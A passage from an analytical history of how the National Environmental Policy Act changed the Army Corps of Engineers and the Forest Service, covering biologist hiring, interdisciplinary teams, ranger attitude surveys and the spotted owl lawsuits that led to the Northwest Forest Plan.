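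Instead, the Service announced that NEPA reinforced what it was already doing. For at least two years it requested no new funds or personnel to comply with the act, although it admitted to having little experience with water quality, wildlife habitat or the downstream effects of straightening a stream. By the end of 1971 it had prepared 87 detailed statements on water projects, compared with the Corps's 435.

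Andrews considered three explanations. The agencies' missions would have suggested the opposite of what happened. Their organisation explained part of the difference, because the Corps was larger and more independent, and its big projects could absorb the cost of extra studies. But the pressure on each agency explained more. Environmental groups sued the Corps six times in the first eight months and had won at least eight cases by the end of 1971, while the press treated it as a symbol of callousness towards nature. The Service was less visible to urban environmentalists, and friendly congressional committees protected it. Its first NEPA lawsuit, over Chicod Creek in North Carolina, came only in late 1971.

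The Service lost an early ruling in that case in 1972, and its watershed administrator, an outspoken traditionalist, retired. By 1974 it had rewritten its guidelines to a standard comparable to the Corps's and begun ecological training for more than 400 people in key positions. Unlike hiring a new profession, retraining existing staff might produce competent impact statements without bringing in anyone who had chosen a career in protecting fish.

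The first step in Taylor's causal chain is weaker than it looks, because an agency can put off the work that an assessment duty creates or share it among its existing staff. The Corps hired quickly because it was also under attack, which supports Friesema and Culhane's view that pressure from citizen groups and the courts led agencies to hire.

One of Andrews's results does not fit the rest of the chain well. Officials at both agencies reported substantive effects on about 6 per cent of their authorised projects, despite the difference in statements, staff requests and lawsuits. The survey came less than two years after NEPA took effect, perhaps too early for new specialists to have had much influence. Corps officials attributed nearly three-quarters of their NEPA-related changes to pressure from outside the federal government, while at the Service the most common cause of postponement was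 comments from other federal agencies. Biologists in the wildlife agencies had long opposed the Service's stream work, and from outside they were filling the role for which the Corps was hiring its own biologists.

Andrews also compared Corps districts with one another. Opponents had sued 27 per cent of the districts that answered:

| Effect of NEPA on Corps projects | Share located in districts that had been sued |
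|---|---|
| Cancelled | 100% |
| Postponed | 58% |
| Significantly changed | 35% |

If lawsuits had made no difference and projects were spread evenly, each share should have been near 27 per cent. The shares for cancellations and postponements are far above that, while the share for significant changes, the kind of result a specialist bargains for, is only slightly above it. This suggests that in the first two years litigation stopped projects much more effectively than it improved them. The evidence isn't conclusive, because opponents probably sued the districts with the worst projects, and those projects might have struggled anyway.

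### Other reasons to hire biologists

The Corps had begun to change before NEPA. Until the late 1960s it judged applications to build or fill in navigable waters by their effect on shipping. In 1968 it added fish and wildlife, pollution and the general public interest to the criteria. The following year it refused to let a developer fill a productive Florida marsh for a trailer park, and a federal appeals court upheld the refusal in *Zabel v. Tabb*. *Turning "green"* (Martin 1992), an MIT thesis on organisational change in the Corps, covers 1962 to 1991, a period that begins eight years before NEPA.

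Permit work later created many environmental jobs at the Corps. Section 404 of the 1972 water pollution law, now part of the Clean Water Act, required anyone discharging dredged or fill material into the country's waters to obtain a Corps permit, and court rulings extended this to most wetlands. An interviewee in the *Engineer Memoirs*, asked whether the permit programme had brought in new disciplines, said that NEPA had done that earlier but that permits had a tremendous effect on staff numbers. The Portland District issued 349 permits in 1980 and 843 in 2001. Biologists who work on permits review outside projects, such as a developer's marina, and their advice is backed by the legal power to refuse a permit. They aren't arguing with the Corps about its own dams, so a count of all the Corps's biologists overstates how many NEPA put in a position to become internal advocates.

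Falling dam budgets do not explain the first hires well, because the Corps's budget grew faster than prices in the 1970s. It rose from $1.3 billion in 1971 to an estimated $3.2 billion for 1980, while prices roughly doubled. Funding tightened later. The Corps spent about $3.1 billion on civil works in 1987, after seven more years of inflation, and a 1986 law made local sponsors pay at least a quarter of a project's cost. But the engineers could already see trouble coming in the early 1970s, because good dam sites were running out and city voters had little use for rural flood control. Andrews noted that by the 1974 budget year more than a third of the Corps's study money went to a new programme of urban studies. He thought the Corps's leaders had treated NEPA "entrepreneurially", as an opportunity to find popular work.

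President Carter's review of water projects began in February 1977, too late to have caused the early hiring. The Corps had eleven of the first eighteen projects on his list and ten of the fourteen he added. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers wrote at the time that the review had "dropped the curtain" on planning as it was before NEPA. Clark is more sceptical, because Congress blocked the reforms that would have reduced the Corps's independence. Catton and Godfrey (2012), in *Steward of Headwaters*, a history of the St Paul District, stress the precedent of a president challenging the Corps's close relationship with Congress. They also write that the workload was already declining in 1978 as construction costs and environmental objections reduced the number of proposals.

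These causes reinforced one another but acted at different times. NEPA and the lawsuits best explain why biologists and archaeologists entered district planning in the early 1970s. Permits explain much of the later growth in their numbers, and the shortage of new dams helps explain why senior officers came to want environmental work for its own sake.

### How long the change lasted

Those officers took years to change. In 1985 the chief, E. R. Heiberg, met with about 75 senior leaders to discuss the Corps's purpose, and put Henry Hatch, then director of civil works, in charge of strategic thinking. "Many of us in those days couldn't spell 'environment'", Hatch told a reporter in an article republished by CNN Money (1990). He was joking, but the remark is hard to square with the idea that the Corps had supposedly absorbed the subject a decade earlier. The formal change of mission came in June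 1990, when, according to the National Research Council's *New Directions in Water Resources Planning* (1999), an inconspicuous Army policy statement made environmental restoration a priority. Congress made environmental protection one of the Corps's primary missions the same year.

Evidence that the Corps changed what it did is harder to find. *Organizational change and marine environmental protection* (1991) examined a decade of decisions about where to dump the mud that the Corps dredged from harbours and estuaries. Neither the volume of dredging nor the frequency of dumping close to shore declined, and the study concluded that internal reorganisation had not affected either. The study covers only one activity, in which ports pressed hard for cheap disposal. But it examines what the Corps did, which is better evidence than its guidelines or organisation chart.

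The new staff also did not change how the Corps justified its largest projects. In 2000, after a complaint by the Corps economist Donald Sweeney, investigators examined a study for a $1.2 billion expansion of locks on the Upper Mississippi. Clark recounts that the Army's inspector general found an institutional bias towards building the largest projects possible. That year Glennon and Thorson, in *Federal Environmental Restoration Initiatives*, still left open whether the Corps's restoration work was a fundamental change or business as usual.

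Martin Reuss, the Corps's senior historian, thought the progress was real. In Boston University's *A Greener Corps?* he attributes it to staff turnover, which removed many of the "old timers" who had resisted environmental limits, and to tighter federal funding and growing expertise in state and local governments. William Lowry, a political scientist whom Clark cites, concluded in 2003 that some offices were pursuing the new goals and others the old ones.

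The St Paul District was among the Corps' greener offices. It covers Minnesota and Wisconsin, which had two of the country's most aggressive wetland protection programmes. Many of its employees stayed for years because they liked living there. Catton and Godfrey considered whether this attachment to the region explained the district's record, but suggested that the district's geography and politics might matter more.

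## A place in planning: interdisciplinary teams in the Forest Service

The Army Corps's new biologists spent much of their early time on dams that engineers had already designed. The Forest Service plans a steady flow of smaller projects, such as timber sales, trails and roads, so its specialists had many more chances to join the planning at the start. For a project of any size, a line officer (a district ranger or forest supervisor) appoints an interdisciplinary team of specialists to prepare the assessment. Stern, Predmore and colleagues (2010), in *The meaning of the National Environmental Policy Act*, report that nearly 8,000 employees worked on almost 6,000 NEPA reviews in 2006, at a cost of $365 million. A biologist on such a team regularly takes part in planning, but the line officer still makes several of the most important decisions.

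### Kaufman's rangers

In *The Forest Ranger* (1960), Herbert Kaufman asked how an agency that left so many decisions to rangers scattered across the country got such consistent results. The Forest History Society's *New Faces, Changing Values* summarises his answer. The Service recruited technically skilled men who were willing to conform, then gave them a multivolume manual that settled most decisions in advance, from burning permits to huge timber sales. Rangers kept diaries and filed reports. The Service also moved them every two or three years, so a man's successor was likely to discover anything he had done differently. *Changing Social and Legal Forces Affecting the Management of National Forests* (Apple, 1997) notes that Kaufman also saw these moves make the Service the only constant in a ranger's life.

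The recruits also had similar backgrounds. Most of the foresters and engineers who led the agency were white men from rural, middle-class families. They had each trained in one of 27 forestry programmes, which emphasised timber and required little knowledge of anything else in a forest. In the mid-1960s a senior forester told new colleagues, "As professional foresters, we know what's best for the land."

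Brown and Harris (1992), in *The United States Forest Service*, point out that Kaufman found rangers had effectively blocked three national policies, including controlled burning, partly because the policies conflicted with their own values. So rangers' values affected forest management even in this disciplined agency. But since nearly all the rangers had the same training, few people at a planning meeting would have known or cared much about goshawks.

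### From proposal to decision

In the 1980s and 1990s, planning a timber sale took roughly six steps. Suppose a ranger wanted to sell 8 million board feet of timber from twenty patches of forest and build four miles of road to reach them.

1. **Proposal.** The long-term plan for the forest had already assigned the valley to timber production, and the district had a volume target to meet. The ranger approved a statement of the project's purpose, here to supply 8 million board feet, and appointed a team. It might include a forester, a wildlife biologist, a hydrologist, an archaeologist and a road engineer.
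2. **Issues.** The team asked the public and other agencies what worried them, a stage called scoping, and added its own concerns. The biologist reported a goshawk nest near three of the patches. The ranger decided which issues were significant enough to shape the analysis.
3. **Alternatives.** The team drew up several versions of the sale, along with the option of doing nothing. The biologist argued for a version that left out the three patches and shortened the road.
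4. **Effects analysis.** Each specialist predicted what each version would do to the resource they knew about. The biologist wrote that the original layout would probably drive the goshawks away.
5. **Draft.** The team published its draft, took comments and answered them. A state wildlife agency or an environmental group could now use the biologist's finding.
6. **Choice.** The ranger, or the forest supervisor for a larger sale, chose a version and signed a document explaining why. It could be the original, the biologist's version or a mixture of the two.

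The biologist had the most influence while the team was drawing up alternatives. Moving a boundary on a map was easy then, and the ranger had not yet publicly defended a layout. Some changes happened even earlier, when a forester and a biologist looked over a map together and dropped a patch before anyone wrote it down. The published statement would show only the improved proposal, so a researcher who compared drafts with final decisions would miss the biologist's influence.

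The biologist had little say over the purpose of the project. If the purpose was to supply 8 million board feet, the ranger could reject a version supplying 3 million for that reason. The forest plan was also hard to reopen. Ackerman (1990), in *Observations on the Transformation of the Forest Service*, explains that a decision about one project could rest on several layers of broader decisions the agency had made years earlier. Ackerman, a lawyer who had worked for the Service for ten years, thought that NEPA had made it consider how managing one resource affected the others. But the agency found this analysis much easier than balancing the resources in its decisions.

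Biologists also had a financial reason to accept timber sales. *National Forest Timber Management Over the Past Decade* (Farnham and Mohai, 1995) quotes the forest economist Randal O'Toole, who argued that timber sales brought in more funding than the recreation, wildlife or watershed programmes. Managers who wanted money for those resources therefore had to support timber sales. A biologist who stopped a sale to protect a nest might lose the money for habitat work elsewhere in the district.

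Ackerman also reports that the Service, despite internal dissent, often decided to sell timber in roadless areas without adequately studying how logging would affect their wilderness character. Courts had repeatedly required such studies. The Service picked sales it considered uncontroversial and hoped nobody would appeal. When somebody did, it withdrew the decision because it would almost certainly have lost in court. This is unusually direct support for Taylor's argument that specialists need outsiders, because the staff's objection was the same whether or not anyone appealed, and managers gave way only when someone did. Ackerman does not say how many sales followed this pattern.

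### Who joined the teams

Until about 1970, most of the Service's professional employees were foresters. According to the U.S. Forest Service's *Number of PFT Botanists, and Fisheries and Wildlife Biologists* (2007), the agency had 104 permanent full-time wildlife biologists in either 1971 or 1974 (the tables give different years). It had 119 in 1975, too few for each of the roughly 150 national forests to have its own. The number rose to 446 in 1980, 688 in 1990 and 899 in 1993. By 1994 the Service also employed 338 fisheries biologists and 106 botanists.

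The number of wildlife biologists grew while the agency was shrinking. Between 1980 and 1990 the Service eliminated about 5,000 positions, many of them after a 1985 deficit-reduction law forced cuts. Jobs in engineering and range management fell between 1983 and 1992, while employment outside forestry generally rose. In 1997 biologists and botanists were still only 4 per cent of the workforce, about 1,200 people out of just over 30,000, but their seats on the interdisciplinary teams gave them influence out of proportion to their numbers.

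Other new arrivals included hydrologists, archaeologists, economists and sociologists, and colleagues called them all "ologists". The mix of disciplines on the teams remained uneven. In *Forest Service interdisciplinary teams*, Cerveny, Blahna and colleagues (2011) surveyed the leaders of teams that had assessed 106 recreation projects between 2005 and 2008. The teams were large and drew on many disciplines, but social scientists had only a modest role, even though recreation projects raise many questions about people.

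The newcomers weakened the culture that Kaufman had described because they had formed their loyalties elsewhere. The Forest History Society cites studies from the 1980s which found that older foresters in management had typically joined between the ages of 19 and 24. The ologists joined at about 30, after attending graduate schools that encouraged independent research and loyalty to a discipline. Many older timber managers said openly that they considered wildlife management an unwelcome limit on logging. Some specialists argued back and were nicknamed "combatologists".

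Surveys by J. J. Kennedy and J. A. Mincolla, which Apple summarises, found that conflicts between professional loyalty and agency loyalty troubled new biologists more than new foresters. They also found that the Service most rewarded loyalty to itself, hard work and getting along with people in interdisciplinary teams. Rewarding people for getting along could help a biologist whom a forester might otherwise ignore, but it could also discourage a biologist from holding up a sale that everyone else on the team wanted to finish.

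### The rangers of 1981 and 1990

Specialists could join every team without changing the views of the decision-makers. In 1981 B. W. Twight surveyed 400 district rangers and 57 forest supervisors, all line officers in the Service. Twight and colleagues later concluded from the survey that the rangers' attitudes resembled those of commercial forest users and conflicted strongly with those of environmentalists. The researchers blamed the practices Kaufman had described, such as hiring mainly from one profession and promoting from within, and saw little chance of internal dissent.

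Brown and Harris repeated thirteen of the questions in the summer of 1990. They mailed questionnaires to a random sample of 344 district rangers and to 124 forest supervisors, and received usable answers from 72 per cent of the rangers and 56 per cent of the supervisors. On seven of the questions, respondents rated a policy from 1 (favourable) to 5 (unfavourable), with 3 as the midpoint. The rangers' average scores changed as follows on four of them:

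| Policy for the national forests | 1981 | 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Produce more wood | 2.35 | 3.91 |
| Use herbicides on brush | 1.96 | 3.02 |
| Develop forage for livestock | 2.23 | 3.06 |
| Develop energy and other minerals | 2.08 | 2.84 |

The change on wood production was the largest, and it was larger still among supervisors, whose average moved from 2.21 to 3.99. On the other six questions, respondents placed themselves between two opposing statements on a seven-point scale. Rangers leaned towards economic growth over environmental protection in 1981, with an average of 4.70, but clearly favoured environmental protection by 1990, with an average of 2.57. They moved less on preserving nature for its own sake, from 5.61, well on the side of using nature to produce goods, to 4.14, close to neutral.

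Twight's forecast was therefore wrong about the rangers' attitudes, but members of the new professions had not replaced the old rangers. Professional foresters still held most line posts, and the rangers had been in the Service slightly longer on average than those of 1981. Either long-serving foresters had changed their minds, or the foresters who became rangers in the 1980s had different views from those they succeeded. The surveys can't show which happened because they did not follow the same individuals.

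The rangers' years of service make generational change plausible. The rangers of 1981 had averaged 18.6 years in the Service, so a typical one had joined in about 1962. A typical ranger in 1990 had joined in about 1970, when the environmental movement was strong and NEPA was new. Such a ranger could have brought greener views from college and kept them, without learning them from a biologist.

Rangers' attitudes matter here only if they could act on them. Paul Culhane, who had studied the politics of impact statements with Friesema, replied to Twight in 1990 that managers had arguably "no freedom at all" to ignore pressure from organised groups and follow their own values. Brown and Harris disagreed. In their survey, 65 per cent of line officers disagreed that the agency could do little to change the most important policies affecting the forests, though this shows only how the officers saw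 their own power. Brown and Harris conceded that changed attitudes were necessary but not sufficient, since Congress controlled the money and had not followed the Service's plans to put more of it into wildlife and recreation.

Other surveys compared the newcomers with their colleagues. A 1990 survey described by the Forest History Society found that women in the Service were more concerned about the environment than men, and more in favour of cutting less timber and designating more wilderness. Another found similar beliefs among employees from non-traditional professions, whether men or women. Brown and Harris similarly concluded from a preliminary analysis that hiring women, ethnic minorities and people from other professions did make values in the agency more diverse. Later studies found little or no difference between men and women on general environmental issues, which suggests that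 profession may have mattered more than sex. Male foresters' views may also have moved closer to those of the newcomers.

### What NEPA work is for

Stern and colleagues instead asked what employees thought the assessments were supposed to achieve. In May 2008 they invited 6,277 people who worked on NEPA to complete an online survey, and 3,321 did. They compared 1,948 people who mainly served on interdisciplinary teams with 355 line officers, 153 people in advisory roles and 392 who both advised and served on teams. They then held five focus groups with headquarters staff, regional coordinators and agency lawyers to discuss the results.

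Team members and line officers agreed that the main purpose was to disclose environmental effects to the public, but they differed on how to recognise success. Respondents could choose up to three measures from a list. A final decision that minimised environmental harm was chosen by 38 per cent of team members and 24 per cent of line officers, and getting the project carried out by 31 per cent of team members and 40 per cent of line officers.

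The average ratings were closer together. On a seven-point scale, team members rated minimising environmental harm 5.75 as a measure of success, and line officers rated it 5.46. Answers within each group typically varied by far more than that difference, so you could not predict much about someone's opinion from their job. The team members included foresters and engineers, so the comparison is not between biologists and foresters.

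Stern and colleagues attributed the difference to the people each group had to answer to. Line officers faced pressure from above to deliver measurable results, such as board feet of timber or miles of restored stream, and future budgets depended on these results. One respondent called them "quantifiable widgets". Team members answered to the line officer, but many also felt responsible to their scientific discipline and to the local people they met through their work. One employee with thirty years' experience had known only a handful of line officers who used NEPA to improve their decisions, and thought most treated it as something to "get through".

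If this explanation is right, promoting biologists to line posts may change less than it seems likely to, because a biologist who becomes a ranger also takes on the timber target. The survey did not compare line officers from different professions, so it doesn't test this.

Team members also gave more weight to avoiding lawsuits. On the same scale, they rated protection from litigation as a purpose of NEPA work at 4.01, compared with 3.22 for line officers. This fits poorly with Taylor's argument that the threat of a lawsuit is the specialist's main source of leverage. Specialists may want to avoid lawsuits because they have to rewrite the analysis if the agency loses. They may dislike the threat of a lawsuit even if it makes their managers listen to them. The threat may also encourage the padding that Karkkainen described.

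### Changing the agency or joining it

Ackerman argues that the Forest Service was already changing when NEPA arrived, in response to the same public concern that had produced the law. The Service had proposed the 1960 act that listed the purposes of the national forests. It even renamed recreation "outdoor recreation" so that it would come first in an alphabetical list, ahead of range and timber. These steps could have been little more than public relations, and federal policy still strongly favoured timber. According to *Managing Multiple Uses on National Forests, 1905-1995*, administrations and Congress focused on increasing the timber supply throughout the 1970s, and the Service was optimistic that it could do this while avoiding or reducing the environmental damage. A biologist whose job was to reduce the damage from a growing timber programme fitted easily into that policy.

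The National Forest Management Act of 1976 required a comprehensive plan for each national forest and set unusually detailed standards for managing it. The Service had to follow NEPA's procedures when it wrote the plans, so Ackerman found it difficult to separate the effects of the two laws. The number of wildlife biologists nearly quadrupled between 1975 and 1980, around the time of the act. This suggests that NEPA alone had created only modest demand for them, or that the Service had relied on borrowed and temporary specialists, whom the figures leave out.

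Lawsuits over sex discrimination also brought in some of the new people. In 1973 Gene Bernardi, a sociologist at the Service's research station in Berkeley, sued after a supervisor chose to wait for a male applicant instead of hiring her. A later class action led to a settlement, which a court approved in 1981. The settlement required the Service's California region to have women in more than 43 per cent of the jobs in each series and grade. Nationally, women held fewer than 2 per cent of the agency's full-time professional jobs in 1976. By 2004 about a third of district rangers and forest supervisors were women.

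The settlement and the environmental laws reinforced each other. The laws created posts in recreation management, sociology and similar fields that many women had entered because forestry offered them fewer opportunities. Geri Larson's career shows how assessment work could lead to a line post. She had a forestry degree and wanted to work in the field, but the Service kept her in research and public information until 1972, when she became California's regional environmental coordinator and wrote the region's policy on carrying out NEPA. In 1978 she became the first woman to hold a line post, as deputy supervisor of the Tahoe National Forest.

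Kaufman's account suggests that the Service would absorb newcomers like these. An early study had found that employees' outlook moved closer to the agency's the longer they stayed. By 1989, however, a survey of a small, select group of employees found that they identified with the agency less than employees had in 1970. They wanted it to reward care for healthy ecosystems and concern for future generations, but thought these were among the values it rewarded least. They thought it mainly rewarded loyalty, meeting targets and promoting its image. The newcomers had evidently not adopted all of the agency's old values, even though its old incentives remained.

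In 1995 the *Policy Studies Journal* published a set of papers on change in the Forest Service that examined budgets, timber, recreation, hiring, lawsuits and Congress to look beyond employees' attitudes. The introduction, *The Forest Service Since the National Forest Management Act* (Mohai 1995), noted that most evidence of change had so far come from asking employees. In a 1994 survey, for instance, the vast majority of line officers and other staff said that the agency had changed significantly and in the right direction, though not yet far enough. Farnham's paper on budgets found significant shifts in funding priorities. Mohai thought the papers made a strong case that the courts and Congress were major causes of change.

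The timber figures also suggest that outside pressure mattered more than the specialists' numbers. The following table sets the Forest Service's count of wildlife biologists beside the volume of timber it offered for sale, as Farnham and Mohai report it:

| Year | Wildlife biologists | Timber offered (billion board feet) |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 503 | 11.5 |
| 1990 | 688 | 11.1 |
| 1991 | 811 | 6.2 |
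| 1992 | 895 | 5.1 |
| 1993 | 899 | 4.4 |

The Service added 185 biologists between 1985 and 1990 but offered almost as much timber as before. Then the volume fell by 44 per cent in one year. About four-fifths of that drop came from the Pacific Northwest, where litigation over the northern spotted owl was under way. If specialists had been reducing the cut sale by sale, the decline should have been more gradual and more widespread. But the Service also offered 37 per cent less timber in the rest of the country in 1993 than in 1990, so changed values and the specialists' influence may also have contributed.

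The total volume of timber sold is a crude measure of what a team does, since a team can protect a nest or a stream without reducing it. The available figures on logging methods are also inconclusive. Clearcutting, which removes all the trees from an area at once, fell from 73 per cent of the acres in the main types of harvest in 1987 to 54 per cent in 1991, but the 1991 share was only slightly lower than those of 1984 and 1985. In the Service's Northern Region, clearcutting rose from 40 per cent in 1984 to 69 per cent in 1991.

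After 1993 the number of wildlife biologists fell as well, to 799 in 1994 and 650 in 2007. One reason may be that fewer timber sales meant less assessment work and less of the money O'Toole had described. But the number of fisheries biologists hardly changed between 1994 and 2007, and the number of botanists rose from 106 to 157, so some specialists' posts had come to depend less on timber.

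## Lawsuits as a source of authority: the northern spotted owl

Most of the sudden fall in Forest Service timber sales after 1990 happened in the Pacific Northwest, where environmental groups were suing to protect the northern spotted owl. The owl depends on old-growth forest. *Changing the Management of Public Land Forests* (Hungerford 1994) describes old growth as conifers at least 200 years old, with standing dead trees and fallen logs among them. By the early 1990s perhaps a tenth of the original old growth was left, most of it on land managed by the Forest Service and the Bureau of Land Management. The forests west of the Cascade Mountains also supplied about a quarter of the country's softwood harvest in the 1980s, according to *The World's Largest Ecosystem Management Plan* (Blumm, Brown and Stewart-Fusek 2022).

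Government biologists had recommended protecting the owl since 1973, with little result. Twenty years later, mostly because of court orders, a team of scientists was drafting forest policy for parts of three states, and its leader was about to become chief of the Forest Service.

### Warnings and weak plans

In 1973 a committee from several agencies, worried by falling owl numbers, recommended listing the owl under the Endangered Species Act. Two years later Eric Forsman estimated the owl's population in a master's thesis, some of the first research on the bird.

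The National Forest Management Act of 1976 required the Forest Service to plan for a diversity of plants and animals. The Service's regulation implementing the act had a central requirement to "maintain viable populations" of native vertebrates, as Judge William Dwyer (1991) quotes it in *Seattle Audubon Soc. v. Evans*. A viable population has enough breeding animals, spread widely enough, to ensure that it survives in the area. Since nobody can monitor every species, the Service had to choose "indicator species" whose numbers would suggest how other wildlife was doing. The owl became an indicator for old growth. Unlike NEPA, the viability rule set a substantive standard.

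The Service's early owl plans did not come close to satisfying its critics. A 1984 EIS restricted logging only within a small zone around known owl habitat. After environmental groups appealed, the Service proposed 550 protected areas in 1986, each of up to 2,200 acres, but it would have kept cutting 60,000 acres of old growth a year. Even on conservative estimates, the owl would have lost nearly half its remaining habitat within fifty years. About 40,000 people wrote in, some because they thought the plan would ruin the timber industry. Two Washington State departments, including the game department, objected that the plan did not meet the requirements of the forest management act. The final version, in 1988, enlarged the protected areas on the Olympic Peninsula to 2,700 acres.

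By then the Service had assessed the problem three times in four years and disclosed much of the harm, but the timber programme had changed little.

The Fish and Wildlife Service, which decides whether to list a species, was no more receptive. Environmental groups had hesitated to ask for a listing because they feared Congress would respond by weakening the Endangered Species Act. When they did petition in 1987, the agency refused to list the owl, even though its own expert on population viability, Mark Shaffer, had recommended listing it. Hungerford cites an investigation by the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, which found that managers had substantively changed the scientific evidence in a study team's report to avoid a listing.

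### The first suits and Congress's shield

Twenty-five environmental groups challenged the refusal. In 1988 Judge Thomas Zilly ruled it arbitrary because the agency had disregarded "all the expert opinion on population viability, including that of its own expert". The Fish and Wildlife Service reconsidered and listed the owl as threatened in June 1990. The groups won largely because of Shaffer's advice, which his managers had been free to ignore before a judge reviewed it.

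In 1989 the Seattle Audubon Society, a bird conservation group, sued the Forest Service over its 1988 plan. A loggers' association also sued, for the opposite reasons. In March Judge Dwyer put 144 timber sales on hold until he could hear the case. The Service then asked for a pause in the case so that it could consult the Fish and Wildlife Service. It said it would produce interim protection for the owl within thirty days, but never did. In August it asked instead for permission to go ahead with eleven of the postponed sales, and Dwyer ended the pause.

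Congress intervened before Dwyer could hold the final hearing. In October 1989 it attached section 318 to a spending bill, ordering the two land agencies to sell large, specified quantities of timber. The section gave the owl some temporary protection, but declared that managing the forests under its terms was "adequate consideration" of the legal requirements in the pending lawsuits. The committee that settled the final text blamed the agencies for failing to resolve the matter themselves. Dwyer lifted his injunction two weeks later. According to Blumm and colleagues, 95 per cent of the resulting sales were in old-growth owl habitat.

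The shield was incomplete because one of its terms allowed the Service to break up important stands of old growth only where necessary to meet the sales quota. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Seattle Audubon Soc'y v. Robertson* summarises Dwyer's ruling on the Cowboy timber sale in Oregon's Umpqua forest. He stopped the sale because the administrative record did not explain why the Service needed it to meet the quota.

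Section 318 applied only to sales in the 1989 and 1990 budget years. It also required the Forest Service to have a new owl plan in effect by the end of September 1990 and to consider the advice of a new committee of scientists.

### The Thomas committee

The Forest Service and other agencies had set up the Interagency Scientific Committee in 1989. Its purpose, according to a description quoted by Blumm and colleagues, was to help the Service "regain the high ground of technical credibility". Jack Ward Thomas, a Forest Service research biologist, chaired it. He specialised in elk, but he understood how animal populations grow and shrink. Forsman was also a member.

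In the spring of 1990 the committee called the agencies' existing plans a "prescription for the extinction of spotted owls". It proposed protecting forest in much larger blocks than those plans had, each big enough for at least twenty pairs of owls where possible, with suitable land between them so that young birds could move from one to another. Most logging inside the blocks would stop. The administration of President George H. W. Bush asked other government scientists to discredit the report, but they could not.

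The committee could not make the Service adopt its strategy. In October 1990, just after the deadline in section 318, the Service withdrew its 1988 plan and announced that it would sell timber in a manner "not inconsistent with" the committee's report. It adopted no new standards under the forest management act and prepared no EIS, so the strategy did not bind it. It also said that it would follow the Endangered Species Act instead of its own viability rule.

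### Judge Dwyer's 1991 ruling

Dwyer declared this arrangement unlawful in March 1991. The Service had to adopt a proper plan for keeping the owl viable. In the meantime, it wanted to keep selling timber in owl habitat as long as the sales followed the committee's advice, but Seattle Audubon wanted the sales stopped. After hearing evidence for eight days, Dwyer on 23 May banned new sales in owl habitat on the national forests of Washington, Oregon and northern California until the Service had a lawful plan. He gave it until March 1992 to adopt one.

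He also found that the Forest Service and the Fish and Wildlife Service had deliberately and systematically refused to obey the wildlife laws. He did not blame the scientists, foresters and rangers at the working level. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Seattle Audubon Soc'y v. Evans* (1991) summarises his finding that higher authorities in the executive branch had directed the refusal.

This finding complicates Taylor's account of bargaining between biologists and line officers. If Dwyer was right, many line officers were not the main obstacle. A district ranger who agreed with the biologist about every nest would still have had to meet a timber target set by people neither of them could bargain with. An injunction affected those people because it stopped the sales they wanted.

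The Forest Service argued on appeal that its duty to plan for viable species lapsed once a species was listed as threatened, because that species was no longer viable. In *Seattle Audubon Society v. Evans*, Judge Schroeder (1991) rejected this argument for the appeals court, holding that the listing had added duties without removing any. The court incorporated Dwyer's whole decision into its own opinion.

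The injunction made the biologists' support more valuable to the Service. In the earlier inequality, the chance of a lawsuit had become a certainty, and the harm from losing had grown from a delay to one road to a halt in new timber sales across owl habitat in three states. The Service could end the halt only with a plan that a judge would accept as keeping the owl alive, and it needed credible biologists to say that the plan would do so.

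### The 1992 ruling on the impact statement

In January 1992 the Service published an EIS that adopted the Thomas committee's strategy, and it approved the plan in March. Seattle Audubon sued again. This time Dwyer ruled under NEPA, and found three faults in the EIS:

1. The Service had assumed that other agencies would follow the same strategy. The Bureau of Land Management did not adopt it in full, and in May a federal committee with power to grant exemptions from the Endangered Species Act exempted thirteen of the Bureau's timber sales.
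2. New research suggested that the owl was declining at an accelerating rate, and the Service had not explained why this did not affect its conclusions.
3. The Service had not properly discussed what the strategy would do to other species that depend on old growth, although it rated their chances of remaining viable as only "low to medium-low".

Some of the evidence on the second fault came from inside the Service. In February 1992, before the Service approved the plan, a staff member named O'Halloran wrote in an internal reassessment that the new information "brings into question the viability rating" in the EIS. Dwyer cited the document. The Service could have answered that the new research was unreliable or unimportant, but it had to give reasons.

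In July Dwyer again barred new sales in suitable owl habitat. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Seattle Audubon Soc'y v. Moseley* (1992) records that the order was to last until the Service revised its standards to comply with NEPA and the forest management act. An appeals court upheld his ruling in 1993.

The Bureau of Land Management was losing similar cases. It managed about 2.4 million acres in western Oregon that the government had taken back from a railway, and for decades had run them mainly for timber. In 1987 it decided that new information about the owl, including analyses by its own biologists, was too preliminary to justify updating its impact statements. Congress protected this decision for several years with another spending-bill provision, which barred challenges to a management plan for being out of date. After the provision expired, Judge Helen Frye ruled in June 1992 that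 the Bureau had violated NEPA. She banned its timber sales in suitable owl habitat until it had studied the new evidence.

### Scientists draft the Northwest Forest Plan

The conflict had become a presidential campaign issue by then. Bush promised timber towns a rewrite of the Endangered Species Act, while Bill Clinton promised a conference. Clinton held it in Portland, Oregon, in 1993, and the vice president and several cabinet members took part. The invited speakers included loggers, scientists, environmentalists and the Archbishop of Seattle. Officials of the Forest Service and the Bureau of Land Management were not invited.

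Clinton then set up three working groups and gave the central task to the Forest Ecosystem Management Assessment Team, which Thomas led. More than a hundred researchers worked on it for ninety days. Clinton told them to consider salmon, the marbled murrelet (a seabird) and other species of old forest as well as the owl, and to produce a plan that Dwyer's court would uphold. He also wanted a predictable supply of timber.

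The team drew up ten options. Only six would have met the goal of protecting the species that depended on old growth, and of those only Option 9, which the team devised near the end, was expected to yield more than a billion board feet of timber a year. Clinton chose it in July.

A biologist ran the team that drew up the alternatives for 24 million acres. But Clinton, like a line officer planning a timber sale, set the purposes and made the final choice. He wanted the land to produce timber, which helps explain why he did not choose a more protective option.

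The two departments adopted the Northwest Forest Plan in April 1994. It put about 30 per cent of the land in new reserves, where managers could generally cut trees only to help old-growth conditions develop. Congress had already closed another 30 per cent to logging, including parks and wilderness areas. The plan also reserved strips along streams to protect fish. The planners expected most of the logging on the 16 per cent of the land outside any reserve, some of which was still old growth.

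Other rules also gave field specialists more authority. Before disturbing the ground, managers had to survey for hundreds of rare species, including fungi, lichens and snails, and leave buffers around some of the sites where surveyors found them. They could not approve a project that would "retard or prevent" the recovery of streams. Blumm and colleagues call this part of the plan a kind of substantive NEPA, because managers had to get results for the streams as well as study them. Before 1994, a district biologist who found a rare snail might have had to ask a ranger to trust their opinion, but now the biologist could cite a rule.

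Environmental groups and the timber industry both challenged the plan. Dwyer upheld it in December in *Seattle Audubon Soc. v. Lyons* (W.D. Wash. 1994), but warned that selling any more timber than it allowed would probably be illegal.

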